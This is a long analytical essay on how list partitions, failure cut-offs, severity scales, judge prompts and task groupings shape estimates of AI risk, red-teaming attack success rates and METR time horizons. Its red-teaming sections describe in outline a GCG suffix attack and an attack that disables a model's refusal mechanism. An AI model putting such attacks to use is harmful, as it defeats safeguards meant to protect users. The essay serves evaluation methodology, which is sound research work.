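In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain and estimated the probability of each diagnosis on a list, knowing that the total had to be 100%. Half had a list with gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions.

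Both groups of doctors read the same facts about the patient. Those with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

The longer list may have improved these judgements by reminding doctors of appendicitis. In another of the experiments, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv considered a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one outcome: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The four averages added up to 164%. These doctors can hardly have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, with each group giving too much weight to the period it was asked about.

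Unpacking also affected decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and headache. Some saw only sinusitis listed as an example of a possible diagnosis, while others saw sinusitis and four more serious conditions. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second.

### Equal shares for each branch

Adding categories to a list can change people's estimates even when the new categories don't remind them of anything they had forgotten. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimate for an event therefore depends on how the list divides the possibilities, an effect called *partition dependence*.

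In one experiment from *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005), members of the Decision Analysis Society divided 100% among five ranges to estimate how large the society would be in five years. Many of the members study such judgements professionally. For half of the participants, "more than 1,000" was a single range, and their median estimate for it was 12%. For the rest, four of the five ranges lay above 1,000, and the median total for those four was 27%.

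Equal shares would have given 20% and 80%, so the members did use what they knew. To see how far equal shares pulled their answers, suppose that a reported probability is a mixture of the person's real belief and an equal share for each branch:

reported probability = w × (branches for the event / all branches) + (1 − w) × p

Here p is the real belief and w is the weight on equal shares. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) attributes a model of this form to Clemen and Ulu. Applied to the society's two medians, the model gives 12 = 20w + (1 − w)p and 27 = 80w + (1 − w)p. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 15 = 60w, so w is 0.25 and p is about 9%. These figures are rough because the medians come from different people.

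The weight was larger when people knew less. Fox and Clemen asked business students where two stock indexes would finish the year, again with lists that split the same range differently. For the familiar NASDAQ index, the median probability of closing at 4,000 or below was 25% when that range was one of four categories and 50% when it was split into three of the four. For the Jakarta index, which most students knew nothing about, the medians were 25% and 75%, exactly what equal shares for every category would give. The same calculation gives a weight of 0.5 for NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta.

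Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but often smaller than early studies found. In an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), the question's wording only implied how to divide the possibilities. The median probability was 30% when the question was whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 15% when it was whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday.

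Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of that paper's studies with 603 Americans. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts seven effects that were smaller than the original but in the same direction, one in line with the original, and two indistinguishable from zero. Ding and Feldman found no consistent effect on people's choices between bets, so the evidence that partitions change decisions is weaker than the evidence that they change estimates. Explicit lists, like those in the membership and stock index experiments, may have stronger effects than wording alone, but Ding and Feldman did not test them.

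### "Loss of control" as one branch or three

Suppose a survey asks experts what is most likely to cause the worst AI disaster of the next decade. The form lists four causes, namely misuse, accidents, loss of control and anything else, and the answers must add up to 100%. A second version splits loss of control into three kinds and leaves the other causes alone, making six branches. An expert who really believes that loss of control has a 10% chance of being the cause would give these totals for it under the mixture formula:

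| Weight on equal shares | One branch of four | Three branches of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect of the list) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 (Decision Analysis Society) | 13.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 (students on NASDAQ) | 17.5% | 30% |
| 1 (students on the Jakarta index) | 25% | 50% |

Even with the lowest weight found in the experiments, splitting the branch raises the estimate by almost half. The survey's designers could also lower the same expert's estimate to 11.7% by splitting misuse into three kinds and leaving loss of control as one branch of six.

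Suleymanov proposes a different formula, in which people compromise between reporting their real beliefs and remaining noncommittal. The model raises each belief to a power λ, usually between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If λ is 0.5, the other three causes have a 30% chance each, and the three kinds of loss of control are equally likely, then:

- one branch of four: √0.1 / (√0.1 + 3√0.3) = 16%
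- three branches of six: 3√0.033 / (3√0.033 + 3√0.3) = 25%

Both formulas predict a higher total after the split, but the size of the increase depends on the formula and the expert's knowledge. Suleymanov also found that no single value of λ fit every partition in a coin-toss experiment. For some partitions, assuming that people reported their real beliefs gave a better fit.

### What this means for surveys of AI risk

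No published survey of AI risk appears to have randomly assigned experts to coarser or finer lists of the same causes. The size of the effect in AI forecasts is therefore unknown, and any estimate has to come from other fields.

Suleymanov lists studies that found partition dependence among professional forecasters, options traders, lawyers, doctors and car mechanics, and AI researchers are unlikely to be an exception. They might lean heavily towards giving each category an equal share of the probability, because there are few past AI disasters from which to learn how likely each cause is. But an expert who settled on a figure years ago may report it whatever categories the form lists.

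A survey can avoid a list by asking about one risk at a time, but this encourages respondents to think of two outcomes, "it happens" and "it doesn't", with an equal share of 50% each. If that equal share gets a weight of 0.25, someone who believes the risk is 10% would report 20%. This bias is hard to notice because the estimates for the two outcomes can still add up to 100%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of students for a patient's chance of surviving a hospital stay and another for the chance of dying, the averages were 78% and 21%. If a survey asks separately about several mutually exclusive causes, the answers may add up to more than 100%, as they did for the four outcomes after a heart attack.

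A list with many kinds of misuse and one branch for loss of control would tend to produce a lower estimate for loss of control than a balanced list would, so none of this shows that published estimates of AI risk are too high. If one survey gives an estimate of 15% and another gives 25%, the difference may reflect different lists rather than different opinions, and a reader who has only the two totals cannot tell which.

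### Reducing the effect of the list

The most informative remedy is to use several partitions and randomly assign each expert to one of them. If the estimates agree, the choice of partition probably matters little for that question. If they differ, the organisers should report both the gap and the average, because averaging may not remove the bias. In the example with a weight of 0.25, the average of 13.8% and 20% is 16.9%, still well above the expert's belief of 10%.

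The organisers can use the gap to estimate that belief. The two answers differ by 6.25 percentage points and the equal shares differ by 25, so the weight is 6.25/25, or 0.25. Putting this into the mixture formula gives a belief of 10%. The correction works only if the weight and the real belief are the same under both lists. It would fail if the longer list reminded experts of a danger they had overlooked, because their beliefs would then have changed for a good reason.

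Giving every expert both lists creates a further problem, because their earlier answers influence their later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) developed a correction for both this influence and partition dependence in online and workbook surveys. Randomly assigning each expert one list avoids part of the problem, since nobody answers the same question twice.

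Asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove the effect. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and both bounds still depended on the partition.

Another option is to name the parts inside one branch. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would top a business school ranking. Naming Harvard, Stanford and other obvious candidates within that branch did not raise the probability people gave it, but giving each school its own branch raised their combined probability. A survey could similarly describe three kinds of loss of control under one heading. This might not work for less familiar possibilities, since adding a few diagnoses in a single sentence changed the medical students' recommendations.

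Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For a survey, this would mean splitting misuse and accidents about as finely as loss of control. They did not test the advice, and someone still has to decide what counts as a similar level of detail.

Asking experts open-ended questions before they see anyone else's categories can uncover dangers that the organisers missed, but people are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a 1978 experiment on why a car might fail to start. When the researchers moved some causes from the list into "all other causes", people raised their estimate for that category too little and shifted much of the difference to the causes still listed. Experts who write their own lists may overlook causes in the same way, and they still have to divide the possibilities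 into categories. Open-ended questions are therefore better for drawing up a list than for producing probabilities.

There is less evidence on open-ended instructions for red teaming. Even the broadest instructions in Feffer and colleagues' experiment named a domain of harm, so the experiment did not test asking people to find harm of any kind. Their review of creativity research found that telling people to "be creative" can help them produce ideas, but that the benefit depends on the task and the rest of the instructions. Since the best level of specificity differed between domains and between target models, a team that can run only one exercise would do better to divide its attempts among broad, medium and specific instructions than to choose one level. It should name several specific harms in each domain, so that the result does not depend on a single example.

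## Choosing severity levels and the cut-off for a failure

Testers have to decide how bad a model's response must be to count as a failure. Feffer and colleagues, for example, counted scores of six or more out of ten as successful attacks. This *cut-off* merged ten levels of severity into two. With a different cut-off, the same scores would have produced different success rates.

### Moving the cut-off

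Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses from each of two imaginary models on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). Model E fails often, but usually mildly, while model F's rare failures are usually severe.

| | Responses scored 1 | Scored 4 | Scored 8 | Failure rate with a cut-off of 4 | With a cut-off of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 840 | 150 | 10 | 16% | 1% |
| Model F | 950 | 10 | 40 | 5% | 4% |

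Model F looks safer with any cut-off from 2 to 4, and model E with any cut-off from 5 to 8. F has the lower average score, 1.31 against E's 1.52, but averages measure harm correctly only if each step on the scale adds the same amount of harm. If one response scored 8 does as much harm as w responses scored 4, E's total harm is 150 + 10w and F's is 10 + 40w, so E is safer when w is above about 4.7. If a 4 is an insult and an 8 is a working recipe for a poison, w is surely much higher than that.

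Some rankings do not depend on the cut-off. Let R(c) be the share of responses that score c or higher, and let w_c be the harm assigned to a score of c. Then:

average harm = w₁ + (w₂ − w₁) × R(2) + (w₃ − w₂) × R(3) + … + (w₁₀ − w₉) × R(10)

If a higher score never means less harm, none of the differences in brackets is negative, so a model with a lower failure rate than another at every cut-off cannot have a higher average harm, whatever the weights. A tester can check whether one model has the lower rate throughout by calculating all nine failure rates for each model. If the order of the models changes from one cut-off to another, their ranking by average harm depends on how much worse severe failures are than mild ones, which the tester cannot learn from the scores alone.

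### Eight evaluators and the same responses

Many published attack success rates depend on a definition of harm that the researchers did not choose. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the program or model that judged the responses.

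The researchers then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 2,080 responses, which they had obtained by putting 520 harmful requests to two older Llama models using two kinds of attack. One attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The first author also labelled all 1,040 GCG responses by hand.

On the GCG responses, the measured success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. The eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 responses, including 39 of the 48 that the human annotator counted as successes.

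Changing only the cut-off had a large effect on the success rate measured by one judge, which scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. The human labels also gave 4.6%, but the match is partly luck, because the judge missed 16 of the 48 labelled successes and counted 16 others that were not labelled as successes. For another judge, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off the researchers tried. Its scores clustered at 0 and 10, so moving the cut-off reclassified few responses.

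Two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable to GCG:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other. A numerical cut-off does not explain the disagreement. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 responses in which Llama 3 complied with requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool judges the response without seeing the request, and it flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The gap between the models on the HarmBench classifier was no longer statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

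Larger differences were more stable across evaluators. The second attack, which disables the model's internal mechanism for refusing, had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's under every evaluator.

The human labels come from one person, who applied different standards to different topics. For weapons and hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news, the text had to be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes did not count. These standards are a reasonable way to treat dangerous topics more strictly, but another annotator could choose different ones.

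### The wording of the judge's instructions

A judge that answers only "harmful" or "not harmful" still has an implicit cut-off, which can shift with the wording of its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all based on the same definition of harm. In half the prompts, the judge had to assess each claim in a response separately, and in the other half it had to give a single overall verdict. Half of each group described the judge as a safety expert, and each of the four combinations had three wordings.

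The judge applied all 12 prompts to six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points across the six models. Rewording the prompt while keeping the type of verdict and the description of the judge fixed produced gaps averaging 10.8 points.

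Asking the judge for an overall verdict instead of separate assessments raised the average rates of five models and lowered MiniMax M2's from about 3% to below 0.5%. Making the judge only stricter or more lenient would not have raised some models' rates while lowering another's, so the prompts must also have changed which kinds of response the judge classified as harmful.

The models' rankings changed much less than their rates. Zhang measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of prompts was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.96. For six models, this means the rankings from two prompts typically differed in the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts.

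Most of the reversals involved models in the middle of the ranking. Under one prompt, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8%. Under another, the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%. When Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times, the order of these two models changed between prompts in 83.6% of the samples. This percentage can be high even when only a few prompts reverse the order. It was 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although only one of the 12 prompts reversed their order in the original data.

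The effect of the wording also depended heavily on the category of harm:

| Category | Requests | Gap between highest and lowest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0 |

Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so their 39.6-point gap could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The gaps in all the other categories combined could add less than 3 points. Without copyright requests, the test would have looked much more stable, at least when averaged over the six models. The zero gap for harassment is weak evidence of stability, because the judge found no harmful responses in that category under any prompt.

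Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate. The study also used only one response per request from each model, so new responses could change the order of the models with the closest scores.

### What a severity distribution adds

A single failure rate does not distinguish a model that fails mildly from one that fails badly. OpenAI's researchers looked at both the frequency and the severity of failures when they tested safe completion, a safety training method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as rewarding the model for being as helpful as possible within the safety policy, instead of teaching it either to comply fully or to refuse. During training, the reward for a response is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1, so a mild violation reduces the reward less than a severe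 one.

In one evaluation, human reviewers rated responses from o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completion, as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. When the researchers merged the two lower ratings, the combined share was 15% for o3 and 10% for GPT-5 Thinking, a drop of a third. The share rated unsafe fell by half. The newer model did better at both cut-offs, but its relative improvement was larger when only unsafe responses counted as failures.

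A model also graded the severity of unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among o3's unsafe responses, 42.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). These percentages exclude safe responses, so they could be misleading on their own. For example, if a model with 40 severe failures among 100 unsafe responses produced another 100 unsafe responses, all mild, its severe share would fall from 40% to 20% with no reduction in severe failures. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses overall, so its rate of moderate or high harm per prompt was less than about a third of o3's.

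The two models differ in more than their safety training. When Yuan and colleagues changed only that training, they again found milder failures with safe completion. The simple failure rate rose slightly for malicious requests about illegal activities, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe. A developer who saw only that rate might have concluded that safe completion was worse for such requests.

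Severe failures are usually rare, so a strict cut-off leaves fewer cases to count. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, used trained annotators to grade 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models. They found 1,109 safe responses, 95 of low severity, 39 of medium severity and 7 of high severity. The failure rate depends on the cut-off as follows:

| Lowest level counted as a failure | Failures | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
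|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 141 | 11.3% | 9.6% to 13.2% |
| Medium | 46 | 3.7% | 2.8% to 4.9% |
| High | 7 | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.2% |

The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level, so these rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. They do show that a strict cut-off makes the estimated failure rate less precise. The upper end of the interval for high severity is about four times the lower end, so it would be hard to detect even a halving of the worst failures in a test of this size.

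### How many levels judges can apply

A scale with more levels preserves more information only if judges apply the levels consistently. There is little direct evidence on how many levels judges can apply consistently when grading harm. The closest is *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, including toxic text, moral choices and summaries, on three numerical scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score (1 is perfect) was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100.

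The scale from 0 to 5 did best overall, but this does not show that six levels are ideal. The judges could use fractions, so the study tested the range of numbers rather than the number of levels. The best range also varied by task. It was 0 to 10 for open-ended answers and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings.

Hu and colleagues tested how well language models grade text on their four severity levels. When grading prompts, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.87 for separating safe from harmful and an average of 0.75 across the four levels. When grading responses, its F1 score for separating safe from harmful was only 0.31. It often flagged educational explanations and safe answers that contained alarming words as harmful. Merging levels would not fix these mistakes, because GPT-5 had already put the responses on the wrong side of the lowest cut-off.

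A team can test its severity scale by having two judges grade the same responses independently. If the judges often disagree about which of two neighbouring levels applies, the team can clarify the definitions or merge the levels.

### Cox's argument about risk matrices

Some scales combine how severe a harm is with how likely it is. A *risk matrix* does this with a grid whose rows are levels of frequency and whose columns are levels of severity. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that such grids can give equal ratings to very different risks and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

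*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills get the highest frequency level. The small spill is rated medium because its severity is negligible, while the large one is rated high. But the small spills add up to 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much as the large one.

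Finer levels would reduce such errors but not remove them all. If risk is frequency multiplied by severity, points with equal risk form a downward-sloping curve on the grid. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow such a curve. A point in a higher-rated cell can therefore have a lower risk than a point in a neighbouring lower-rated cell.

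The problem is worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's argument for a two-by-two matrix. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, each scale is split at 0.5, and frequency = 0.75 − severity. Risks with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 fall in the low cell, and their values (frequency times severity) are between 0.125 and 0.141. All other risks fall in the medium cells and have values below 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low risk, so picking the larger of two such risks at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

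Real risks may not follow such an unfavourable pattern. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated, and the calculated risks of the infections rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. But the infections rated medium had higher calculated risks than those rated low. The researchers found reversals only after adding artificial cases. They advise using matrices to inform decisions without letting them dictate the result.

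OpenAI's severity scale has a similar difficulty because it combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. As Yuan and colleagues summarise the levels, harm is negligible if it is extremely unlikely, and high if the worst case is very severe. A response with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe fits both levels. Graders need a rule for such cases, especially in tests of biological risks.

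Defenders of risk matrices reply that the matrices are meant for triage. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to identify the most significant issues and focus attention on them. This is a good defence when the risks differ greatly. Cox showed that a matrix can guarantee that every top-rated risk is larger than every bottom-rated one, but only if it has at least three ratings and no top-rated cell shares an edge with a bottom-rated cell. Triage would not settle the choice between models E and F, which requires an estimate of how many mild failures are as bad as one severe failure.

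## Grouping tasks in capability evaluations

Evaluators who measure what a model can do also have to decide which tasks are versions of one another, which task lengths to group together, and which kinds of work can share a single score. The most influential measure that depends on these choices is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of rising time horizons helped prompt calls to slow down AI development.

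### How METR estimates a time horizon

In early 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software and research, which take skilled people anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

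p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. For each model, the fit estimates h, the value of t at which p is 50% (the 50% time horizon), and β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR's estimate of h for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on about 75% of two-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

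### Family weights

METR sorts its tasks into about 80 families of between one and 20 similar tasks. In the fit, each task has this weight:

weight = 1 / √(number of tasks in its family)

A family of n tasks therefore has a total weight of √n. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. The total weight of 16 similar tasks depends on how the evaluators group them:

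| Grouping of 16 similar tasks | Weight of each task | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| One family of 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Four families of 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Sixteen families of 1 | 1 | 16 |

In principle, this choice could change a horizon a lot. Suppose a suite has 20 one-hour tasks. Sixteen are versions of one puzzle, which a model always solves, and the other four are unrelated tasks, which it always fails. If the puzzles form one family, they have the same total weight as the other four tasks, so the weighted success rate is 50% and the horizon is one hour. If each puzzle is its own family, the success rate is 80% and, with β fixed at 0.6, the horizon is about ten hours.

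In METR's real data, the grouping barely matters. When Alexander Barry of METR dropped the family weights, which is equivalent to putting every task in its own family, the results changed by less than 10% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026).

Splitting METR's task families has little effect partly because no family is large enough to dominate. A family of 20 tasks has 9% of the total weight if all 228 tasks count equally, and METR's weights can lower that share only to about 3%. Regrouping also has little effect when a model does about as well on the tasks in large families as on other tasks of similar length. Barry's check covers only splitting, so it doesn't show what would happen if METR merged its families into a few broad ones.

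Nguyen and Fithian also varied the weights when they compared two new statistical models with a version of METR's. They used four measures of how well each model predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and calculated each measure under three weightings: equal weights for tasks, equal weights for families, and METR's square-root weights. Both new models had better average scores in all 12 comparisons, so that finding does not depend on which of the three weightings is used.

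Grouping tasks into families also affects the confidence interval. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. If METR counted 16 versions of a puzzle as 16 families, the calculation would treat them as independent evidence, and the interval could be too narrow.

Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence than single attempts at eight different tasks.

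### Changing which tasks are included

Changing the tasks in the suite has had much larger effects than regrouping them. In early 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the suite of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the description or the estimated human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and its main comparison of the two suites gives both figures for these seven:

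| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon with 228 tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The order of the seven models did not change, but the trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the longest horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

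METR also switched to different testing software, but its comparisons suggest this explains only a small part of the change. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. Most of the new estimates fall within the original confidence intervals, which are wide because they account for variation in which tasks are sampled.

Removing a few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could have trained their models on those tasks. When Barry used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine learning research. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half.

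Leaving out 34 tasks cut the horizon by 40%, while splitting every family into single tasks changed it by less than 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can influence an estimate. In any case, the drop came from which tasks were included, not from how finely they were grouped.

### Why the trend is steadier than the level

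If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same because the ratio between any two horizons would not change. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose measured horizons rise from 15 minutes to four hours in a year, doubling every three months. If the four-hour tasks really take two hours, horizons doubled only three times, or once every four months.

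That kind of error is hard to rule out because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Barry thinks correcting for noise in the times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports the contrast between level and trend. It recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The check did not change the task families, and it could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled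 people, which could affect the trend.

METR's latest figures again use new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's suite of 228 tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days, but 89 days for models released since 2024. Although the new figure is shorter than the first estimate, showing that progress has sped up also requires comparing estimates with the same starting date. All three estimates indicate very fast growth, between about sevenfold and seventeenfold a year.

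### Length bins

Sorting METR's tasks into groups by length, or *bins*, shows how much evidence supports each part of its curve, although the curve itself doesn't require bins. In December 2025, a critic writing as shash42 counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite. If a model solves half of 14 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 26 percentage points either way. If it solves all 14, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be 19%.

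In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take far more tasks, about 300 highly diverse ones in each bin. This is close to the 299 failure-free trials needed to bound a failure rate at 1%. Eight bins would require about 2,400 tasks, more than ten times as many as METR's suite contains, and splitting each bin in two would double the total.

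The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

A fitted curve needs fewer tasks because it uses results at every length to estimate success at each length. But this means results on very short tasks can change the estimate for very long ones. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

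The effect of bins is easier to see in a benchmark that reports them directly. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, tested models on 108 tasks that involve operating a computer, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails. They sorted the tasks into five uneven bins by the time a person would need:

| Human time (minutes) | Width of bin (minutes) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
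| 0–45 | 45 | 25 |
| 45–90 | 45 | 21 |
| 90–137 | 47 | 24 |
| 137–163 | 26 | 21 |
| 163–360 | 197 | 17 |

GPT-5.5 completed six of the 25 tasks in the shortest bin (24%) and none of the 17 in the longest, where every other model in the comparison also scored zero. With only 17 tasks, a model that scored zero could still have a true success rate as high as 16%.

The cutoff at 163 minutes also affects how the result looks. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks in the bin just below it, or at most two of the 21. If the researchers had merged the last two bins, they could have reported that the best models completed up to 5% of tasks longer than 137 minutes, instead of a drop to zero above 163 minutes.

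The decline in success on longer tasks probably does not depend on how the tasks are binned. GPT-5.5 had six successes in the shortest and longest bins combined, all of them in the shortest. The chance of that would be about 3% if length made no difference, and other models also do worse on longer tasks. The evidence for a decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence for zero success at any particular length.

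The unit of success also affects how models compare on this benchmark. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, so the researchers could report either the share of tasks completed or a partial score. Among models allowed to take several actions at once, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score, 49.5% against 48.9%. The partial scores are too close to establish a winner, but they show that Opus 4.7 completed more tasks without getting further on average.

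### Tasks of the same length but different difficulty

A time horizon uses how long a task takes humans as a stand-in for its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks for 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that it rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

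Evaluators who merged tasks of two to eight minutes with tasks of eight to 30 minutes would lose little information about difficulty, but merging 30-minute tasks with five-hour tasks would lose much more. Equal distances on METR's chart also do not always represent equal progress. A rise from three to 30 minutes is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

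The flat region mainly affects estimates for older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the new curves nearly match METR's. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly from its results, their estimates closely tracked the logarithms of METR's horizons.

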